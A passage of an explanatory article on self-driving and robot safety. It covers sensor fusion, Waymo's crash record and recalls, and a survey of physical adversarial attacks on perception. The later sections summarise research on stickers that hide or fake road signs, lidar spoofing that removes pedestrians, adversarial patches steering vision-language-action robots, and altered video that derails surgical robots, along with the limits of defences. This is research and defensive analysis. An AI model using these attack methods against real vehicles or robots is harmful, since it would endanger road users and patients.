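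The argument about noise is serious because an ordinary car radar produces a coarse picture and receives strong echoes from bridges, signs and drain covers. If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the radar indicates an obstacle, it will respond to false alarms from both, but if it waits for them to agree, it will miss any obstacle that one of them fails to detect. The Uber crash also showed that having more sensors does not guarantee better decisions.

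The comparison with human drivers is weaker, because people also crash in fog and low sun, and a car that matched their eyesight would share this weakness. A camera on a car may not even match human eyesight, since a driver can move their head or shade their eyes. The comparison does show that a good enough visual system can drive where people can see, and a computer may well react faster than they do.

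Musk may have been less sure than his public statements suggest. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 快科技 that relays Electrek's reporting, describes a private message in which he accepted that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but objected that no satisfactory radar existed. It also reports that he overruled Tesla engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Both accounts are second-hand. Electrek argues that high-resolution radar is now widely available. If so, Musk's objection no longer holds.

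### Sensors that fail in different conditions

Fog affects the three types of sensor very differently. A camera needs contrast between an object and its background, and in uniform fog the contrast falls with distance d as exp(−βd), where β measures how dense the fog is. If a camera needs at least 5% contrast, its range is 40 metres when β = 0.075 per metre. Lidar supplies its own light, but the pulse crosses the fog twice, so the returning signal is exp(−2βd) times as strong as it would be in clear air.

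| Distance | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar signal compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 47% | 22% |
| 20 m | 22% | 5% |
| 40 m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 80 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

These values are calculated for ideal fog, and a real lidar also receives false echoes from the droplets. The values show that lidar is a poor backup for cameras in dense fog, but lidar does not necessarily fail sooner than a camera, because a sensitive detector can pick up a very faint pulse.

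A car radar typically works at 77 GHz. Its wavelength is about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. By the usual formulas for absorption in water droplets, its signal would keep more than 90% of its strength in fog on the way to a car 80 metres ahead and back. Raindrops are much larger and weaken the signal more. Heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour would weaken it by roughly a third over the same distance, which a radar can normally tolerate.

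In glare, either radar or lidar can compensate for a blinded camera, including one that someone has blinded on purpose. Radar does not use visible light, and lidar measures its own pulses, though direct sunlight adds noise to the lidar signal.

Sterling Anderson, who once led Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now chief product officer at General Motors, argued for combining different types of sensors in an October 2026 interview with The Verge. According to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*, he said radar measures relative speed directly and keeps working in some conditions that impair cameras, and he called the camera-only approach almost dogmatic. He has a commercial interest, since GM is building a system with cameras, radar and lidar, but he is right about the physics.

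It also suggests a way to handle conflicting sensors. Suppose that 5% of the stationary objects a radar reports are real obstacles, and that the camera shows nothing where the radar reports one. If the camera misses 1% of real obstacles in clear weather and correctly shows nothing for 99% of harmless echoes, the probability of an obstacle falls to about one in 1,900, and the car can drive on. If glare makes the same camera miss 80% of obstacles, the probability is still about one in 25, which is too low to justify an emergency stop but high enough to justify slowing down and alerting the driver.

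The choice of which sensor to trust therefore depends on how clear the camera's view is at that moment, so even a car with radar needs a detector for camera degradation. Degradation is easier to detect with radar than in a camera-only car, which has no radar echoes to compare with the camera image. Repeated echoes from objects missing from the image are a sign that the camera has a problem.

GM plans to introduce its system on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028 and let drivers stop watching the road where conditions allow. In dense fog, radar could still warn the car of a stopped vehicle, but it cannot read lane markings or traffic lights. The car would have to slow to a speed that is safe for what its cameras can see, or give a driver who isn't watching the road far more than 2.5 seconds to take over.

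## Waymo's crash record and its recalls for unfamiliar scenes

Waymo's robotaxis are level 4 cars, which drive with nobody behind the wheel inside a limited area. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) in five American metropolitan areas, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo recalled its software three times, because cars had driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed sections of freeway.

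### Crashes over 271 million miles

On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
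| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Rear-end collision with injury | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known and use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The interval in the top row is wide for such a large reduction because it is based on only three serious crashes, but even its lower end is impressive. The intervals account only for chance, not for a badly chosen human benchmark.

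Waymo bases that benchmark on police reports and official estimates of traffic volume in the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo's cars use, and leaves out freeways. Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so Waymo also weights each part of a city by its share of the robotaxis' mileage.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles per mile instead of crashes per mile. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles before colliding with somebody else's car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

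Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

The traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for higher human crash rates late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which is appropriate for estimating how robotaxis change the safety of a city's traffic, but not for comparing them with a sober driver in a new car. Robotaxis also travel empty some of the time, so fewer people can be hurt in them. Empty trips are unlikely to explain the result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the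 same 82%.

The smallest reduction is in rear-end collisions, which make up 17% of the expected injury crashes and 48% of Waymo's. This may be partly because a car can more easily avoid hitting the car ahead than avoid being hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that when the rate of one crash type falls by a larger percentage than the overall crash rate, that type becomes a smaller share of the remaining crashes. Rear-end collisions can therefore make up a larger share without having become more frequent.

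### Who has checked the comparison

Both the figures and the method come from Waymo. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper from Waymo's own research programme. Outsiders can check the crash counts, which Waymo takes from reports that NHTSA requires and publishes, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

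Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the other cars explains little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study but worked with Waymo on it.

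NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, which both support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The journalist Andrew Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The record does have gaps, particularly for freeways and deaths, but an error in the benchmark would have to be very large to cancel an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

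### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated the necessary distance in *Driving to Safety*. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate λ per mile, the probability of driving m miles without a death is exp(−λm). Setting this to 5%, as in the calculation for SRT-H's eight gallbladders, gives

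m = ln(20)/λ = 3.0/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

At the time, this test seemed nearly impossible. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would have needed twelve and a half years to complete it. Waymo covered more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July.

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody has died. Each death increases the distance a fleet needs to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human one:

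| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo counts three crashes in its category "serious injury or worse", which includes fatal crashes, so at most three of them were fatal. The true number of fatal crashes could be higher, because Waymo leaves a crash out of the category when it cannot obtain the police report. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths up to June 2026, the fleet would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles needed, and with one or more deaths it would need many more miles.

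The national rate is also a crude benchmark for robotaxis because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with national averages. Measuring the death rate precisely would take many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

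The reduction in serious injuries makes it reasonable to expect that Waymo's death rate is also lower than that of human drivers, because many of the same crashes cause both injuries and deaths. However, this is an inference from less severe crashes.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 similar incidents, according to NPR. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

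Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars detected the buses and stopped or slowed down for them. But Waymo had also designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing.

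The features for priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour first appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software began to treat a waiting car as an obstruction. Tests of the prediction component alone could easily have missed this, because the dangerous behaviour came from combining that component with an older part of the software.

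Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

### Whether the school bus remedy worked

The incidents continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 23 incidents by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The fault described in the recall cannot have caused any Atlanta incident that happened before the August release.

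One incident after the update had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance staff. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

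In this case, the software had stopped the car, as the recall intended, and a human mistake started it again. The car should have stayed stopped and asked for a second opinion, because waiting would have taken a few seconds, whereas driving on could have killed a child. The NTSB account does not give the software's confidence that the signals were active. If the software was 95% sure, and the agent answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, the probability that the signals were active was still 50% after the agent's "No".

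On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update, and it wants to determine why. The total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query was still open in mid-November.

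Most of the incidents happened after the update, but the risk at each bus could still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the end of the update and the query, and the fleet was driving more miles every week. However, if the August release had been the only cause, there should have been hardly any incidents after November.

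Waymo told Reuters it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, and how many they passed, before and after the update. Waymo's chief safety officer has said the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure may include buses that were not picking up or dropping off students.

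### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles because, on faster roads, the software might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

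The car had useful information about the danger, as Uber's car did in Tempe, but responded wrongly. Slowing down is a compromise between treating the water as shallow and treating it as deep, but driving in slowly is right only if the water is shallow. A car must not enter deep water at all, because it could lose control even at low speed. A car that cannot judge the depth should use the time it gains by slowing to find out more, and stop or turn around before the water's edge if it still does not know.

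The depth of water on a road is hard to measure because cameras capture only the surface. A detailed map of road heights could help, since the road's height at the edge of a still pool is also the water level. Watching another car cross would be better evidence, but that car may be taller. Stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, so the software needs to recognise the water early enough to brake gently.

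On the day of the incident, Waymo responded by reducing the operational design domain, adding weather restrictions and changing its maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This precaution is sensible because it works even if the software still misjudges water. But it depends on predicting where floods will occur, and a flash flood or burst pipe can put water on a road that no forecast or map has marked as dangerous.

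The restrictions were an interim remedy. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to Transport Topics.

A new software release introduced the school bus fault, but the flood recall covers software dating back to March 2022. Waymo's cars may have had the flood weakness for four years, while driving more than 200 million miles. The lack of a flood recall in that time mainly showed that they had rarely encountered deep water on fast roads.

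### Closed ramps and construction zones

Waymo's third recall concerns freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The software had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

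On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might cross a line of cones to move away from traffic that is merging too closely. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

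Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority relative to other hazards. The car now slows when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, without having to be certain. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

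The changes after the Phoenix incidents did not prevent those in the Bay Area. Better information about planned closures helps a car that misses a sign, but it won't keep a car from crossing cones to avoid something else. Similarly, the school bus update corrected the software's priorities but could not prevent a remote agent's wrong answer. After removing one cause of a dangerous action, a developer still has to test whether other causes can lead to it.

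### When many cars meet the same scene

Robotaxis with the same software are likely to make the same mistake under the same conditions, whereas one human driver may notice a closure sign that another overlooked. The five cars in Phoenix repeated one another's mistake within a single day, as did the seven in the Bay Area. The Poisson intervals in the crash table assume independent events, so they would be too narrow if one fault caused many injuries in a few hours.

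Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days to address the school bus fault, and no authority could retrain all the human drivers in Austin that quickly. But a faulty release can spread through the fleet just as fast, so companies should test each release on a few cars long enough to observe rare scenes before updating the rest.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 created an unfamiliar scene across much of the city. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* attributes the power cut to a fire and reports that Waymo shut down its service. Waymo's remote staff provide information when the software cannot interpret a scene well enough, but they do not steer the cars. They can therefore fall behind when many cars need help at once.

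Suppose 1,000 cars share 50 remote agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so the agents can answer 100 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, if each car needs help once every two hours, the agents receive about eight requests a minute. In a power cut, each car might ask for confirmation at a dark junction, drive for two minutes and ask again at the next one. Each car would then get an answer only once every ten minutes, driving for two of them and blocking a junction for the other eight.

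Doubling the staff would reduce the wait from eight minutes to three, and eliminating it would take 250 agents. Reducing the number of requests makes more sense. Software that can safely cross a dark junction by itself does not need to make a request, and the operator could also send cars to the kerb as soon as the queue starts to grow, before they block the junctions.

If cars ask for help less often, they may make mistakes that a request would have prevented. Judging by the wrong answer in Austin, hurrying the agents would also be dangerous, although nothing in the NTSB account indicates that the agent there was rushed. An operator therefore needs to test remote assistance under heavy load and measure both how long cars wait and how often agents answer wrongly, since a test with one car and one attentive agent would reveal neither problem.

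### Rare scenes and the next software release

There is a good argument that Waymo's approach works despite the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, and the car that drove into the flood was empty. Human drivers make similar mistakes. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that introducing automated cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

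The cars also react quickly. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The child had minor injuries. The car's quick reaction doesn't show whether it should have been going more slowly before she appeared. Blad reports that NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off times, including whether they keep to the speed limits there.

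A low average crash rate can hide a serious weakness in rare scenes. Suppose the fleet has met a particular kind of scene once every million miles, or 271 times in total, and the cars cause an injury in 5% of those encounters. This would add about 14 injury crashes to the existing 183, and the overall reduction in such crashes compared with human drivers would change only from 82% to 81%.

The crash statistics include little of the recalled behaviour, because passing a school bus or delaying an ambulance counts only if there is a crash. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where cars entered the construction zones, and San Antonio is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison. The 82% reduction is therefore no evidence that the cars can handle closed freeway ramps or floods in San Antonio.

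The average also combines many software versions. Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in 2025, or roughly 15 million miles between when the August release was widely introduced and when the November update began. A release with twice the human death rate would have had a 72% chance of driving that far without a death. Results from earlier versions remain relevant because most of the software usually stays the same, but the school bus fault shows that changing one component can create a danger that earlier versions did not have.

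Waymo's crash record is a strong reason to let its cars keep driving on the streets where it collected the data. Before the company expands to freeways or another city, or deploys a new software release, it needs to test separately the scenes that the change could affect. Waymo accepts part of this argument, since it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is ready and the crash record to check that decision afterwards. For rare scenes, it also has to look for dangerous actions that did not end in a crash. Waymo found the first known school bus violation through field monitoring, which picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm.

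## Physical attacks on the perception of cars and robots

Waymo's cars encountered the flooded road and the closed ramps by chance, but people can also alter a scene on purpose to confuse a car or robot, for example by putting stickers on a road sign or shining a laser at a car's lidar. Researchers have fooled laboratory models, some production cars and robot arms this way. The attacks often fail against complete vehicles, but no defence stops all of them.

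### Why a chosen error is worse than a random one

An attacker looks for the change to an image that does the most damage. Let f be the model, x the image, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The attacker wants the change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y) subject to δ ∈ S,

where S is the set of permitted changes. S might contain every change too faint for people to notice, or every pattern that fits on a sticker.

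An attacker's change to an image can shift a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each of the 224 × 224 = 50,176 grey values in an image by +1 or −1 and adds the results. If every pixel changes by one grey level in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by √50,176 = 224. If an attacker instead raises the pixels multiplied by +1 by one level and lowers the others by one level, the total shifts by 50,176, which is 224 times as much. Neural networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in roughly this way. A model can therefore score well on test images with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses changes of the same size.

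False sensor measurements have little effect if the attacker chooses them badly. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes attempts to fool Baidu's Apollo driving software by adding false lidar points without considering how the software would interpret them. None of these attempts made the software detect an obstacle that wasn't there.

An attack on a real object also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore has to maximise the average loss over all these viewing conditions T, E[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)], instead of the loss for a single image. Some patterns work well only in a narrow range of distances. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tests a poster on the road surface that makes a detector report an object that isn't there. In recorded street scenes, the poster worked best at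 9 to 10 metres, a range that a car at 50 km/h crosses in less than a tenth of a second. At shorter distances the camera may not capture the whole poster, and at longer ones the poster fills too little of the image.

### Stickers on road signs

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A research image classifier, which was not part of a production car, misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in about 85% of the frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a production car's sign-recognition system.

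To find out how general the danger was, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They do not say which four, but they name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They reproduced three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that use stickers to hide a sign from the software. The attacker in this test does not know the car's software, so has to design the stickers on a publicly available sign-recognition model and hope they also work on the car.

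Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, giving five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two public models for designing the stickers brought the total to 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

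| Attack | Success on other laboratory models, in the original papers | Combinations that worked on the cars | Frames in which a fully known model missed the sign | Estimated success over a whole approach to that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% on laboratory models in the original papers. Both hid the stop sign from the same car every time. FTE had the best laboratory results but failed on every car. A high success rate on one model is therefore a poor predictor of success on another.

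Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to memory. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after a single detection. If the attack succeeds with probability x in each of m independent stretches of road, it hides the sign throughout with probability x^m. Memory makes it easier to show the car a false sign, since the attack has to succeed in only one stretch, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. With x = 50% and m = 5, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and showing a false one works 97% of the time.

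The last column of the table applies this reasoning to the three attacks. It probably exaggerates the effect of memory, because the stretches share the same sign, stickers and light, and so are not independent. If an attack either works throughout an approach or not at all, memory makes no difference. The road tests also don't fit the explanation well. The car that missed the stop sign was one of the three with a memory, and the car without one resisted all six combinations. Differences between the manufacturers' networks and training data may matter more, but the manufacturers publish neither.

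The test is also too small to show that the other 28 combinations are harmless. By the formula used for SRT-H, three failed attacks in three attempts are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 63%. The low speed also favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but only about three seconds at 35 mph (56 km/h). At normal speed it therefore has far fewer chances to detect the sign at least once.

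False signs have worked more often on real cars, as the formula predicts. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), two production cars drove past false signs ten times per scenario and displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of the runs. A driver can ignore a wrong symbol on the dashboard, but a car that responded to it automatically might brake unnecessarily.

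A wrong detection does not always change what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail against a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. Tests on a detector alone can therefore overstate the danger of an attack, but developers cannot count on the rest of the system to compensate for detection errors, because it can also make them worse, as Uber's planning software did in Tempe.

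### False and missing objects in lidar data

Lidar attacks falsify the sensor's measurements without changing the scene. Attackers can use a laser to make real objects disappear from the lidar's data or to add objects that do not exist. Earlier experiments had worked only at 5 km/h or less. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane from the lidar of a car approaching at up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases in every distance band from 70 metres down to 20. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so it would have detected the pedestrian too late.

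A newer lidar, which marks its own laser pulses to tell them from others, resisted the attack only slightly better. At 60 km/h and under attack, the software missed the pedestrian in every case beyond 40 metres and in half of the cases between 20 and 30 metres. But it also missed the pedestrian about half the time between 20 and 30 metres without an attack, so the attack seems to have had little effect at that range.

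The researchers also attacked a small test vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres before an inflatable car, but during the attack it drove into the car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, it was travelling at up to 15 km/h when it stopped for a wall that did not exist, and it stayed there until the attack ended. This vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, a much simpler method than a robotaxi's combination of lidar, cameras and radar. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar.

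In a larger comparison, *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors against simulated attacks, using 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo's public dataset. The attacks either added false vehicles to the recordings or removed most of the lidar points around real ones. The table shows results for four of the detectors, with accuracy given as mean average precision out of 100. The attack columns cover the densest false vehicles at a fixed place on the road and the widest removal of lidar points.

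| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with false vehicles | False vehicles accepted | Real vehicles missed after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (one scan) | 65.7 | 65.2 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (lidar and camera) | 68.6 | 67.9 | 37% | 68% |
| MSF-8f (eight scans) | 74.4 | 74.1 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT (32 scans) | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. MSF-8f accepted more than half of the false vehicles, but its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points because the score also counts all the real objects in the recordings.

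The more accurate detectors found more of the vehicles whose points the attack had removed, but they also accepted more false vehicles. Zhang and colleagues suspect a common training method, in which developers copy recorded vehicles into other scenes to give the network more examples. These copies look much like an attacker's false vehicles, so the network may have learned to accept vehicles that appear without a plausible shadow or surroundings. This explanation fits the results, but retraining the same detectors without copied vehicles would test it more directly. The percentages come from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues say they still need checking with real lasers.

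### Robot arms and surgical robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a learned policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, π0, and two other learned policies on a real da Vinci research robot. The robot picked up pieces of foam representing dead tissue, or pushed a needle into artificial tissue. The researchers altered the video between the camera and the policy, as an intruder might during an operation that a surgeon supervises over a network. They ran ten trials of each combination, 620 in all. The table shows the successes out of ten when the attacker only wanted the robot to fail.

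| Policy and task | Unaltered video | Random noise | One fixed pattern | New pattern for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, foam | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Diffusion policy, foam | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| π0, foam | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| ACT, needle | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Diffusion policy, needle | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| π0, needle | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Random noise prevented at most one success in ten, while patterns chosen for each image caused every trial to fail. Across all attacks, including those meant to push the robot in a particular direction, its average success rate fell from 72% to 11%. Controlling the robot was much harder than making it fail. Even the most effective method shifted the targeted joint's movement by less than 5% per step on average, although such shifts can add up.

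A supervising surgeon might not notice an attack in time. Nine students from the laboratory watched recordings of attacked trials and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds on average, depending on the type of attack, and by then the instrument was 12 to 43 millimetres off course. The experiment was informal, and surgeons may react faster than students, but an instrument can cause serious injury over a much shorter distance.

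These trials used a real robot on practice materials, not animal or human tissue. The attacker also had full access to the policy, which is realistic only if the developer publishes it or someone steals it. Jin and colleagues describe their study as the first of its kind for learned surgical policies, so there is hardly any evidence on whether an altered object inside the body could mislead such a policy, and a stranger would have little opportunity to put an object there.

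In a warehouse or home, an attacker could leave a printed patch where a robot will see it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies an attacker who can do this but cannot change the model, its training data or the instruction. The attacker wants a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model to make a chosen movement whenever the patch is visible. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues report that a patch significantly reduced success rates in simulation and on real robots, even though the attacker had seen only the beginning of the task. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the position of the patch determines which object the robot fails to handle. The same patch can also work on models the attacker has never examined, so keeping a model secret is not a sufficient defence.

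### What the defences can and cannot do

Adversarial training includes attacks in the training data. Instead of minimising the average loss on ordinary images, developers minimise the average of the worst loss within S:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ ∈ S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where θ stands for the network's weights. This can make a model more cautious about details that an attacker could exploit, but also worse at its ordinary work. When Jin and colleagues trained the ACT policy in this way, its successes with foam fell from nine in ten to three in ten without any attack. Under attack, it succeeded in three trials, two or none, depending on the method. The cost might be lower with more than the 80 demonstrations they had, but a surgical robot that fails seven times out of ten is not safer because an attacker can hardly make it worse.

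Compressing the images before the policy uses them removes some of the fine detail that attacks depend on. This raised the policy's successes from six to eight against a fixed pattern, and from none to three against one type of image-specific pattern. It did not help against changes that resembled a different brightness or contrast, because compression preserves these.

Certified methods offer a proof instead of a test result. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. If that answer has probability p, no change smaller than

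R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58. A sticker that covers 1% of a 224 × 224 colour image and changes each value there by 0.5 has a size of 19.4, over thirty times the certified limit. The proof is correct, but it covers changes too faint to see, and a sticker does not have to be faint.

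Other certified methods cover parts of the image in turn and compare the network's outputs, which can guarantee a result against any patch up to a stated size. This matches a real sticker attack more closely, but the guarantee does not hold if the patch is larger or if the attack changes the lighting of the whole scene. Both approaches also need many passes through the network for each image, which may take too long in a moving car.

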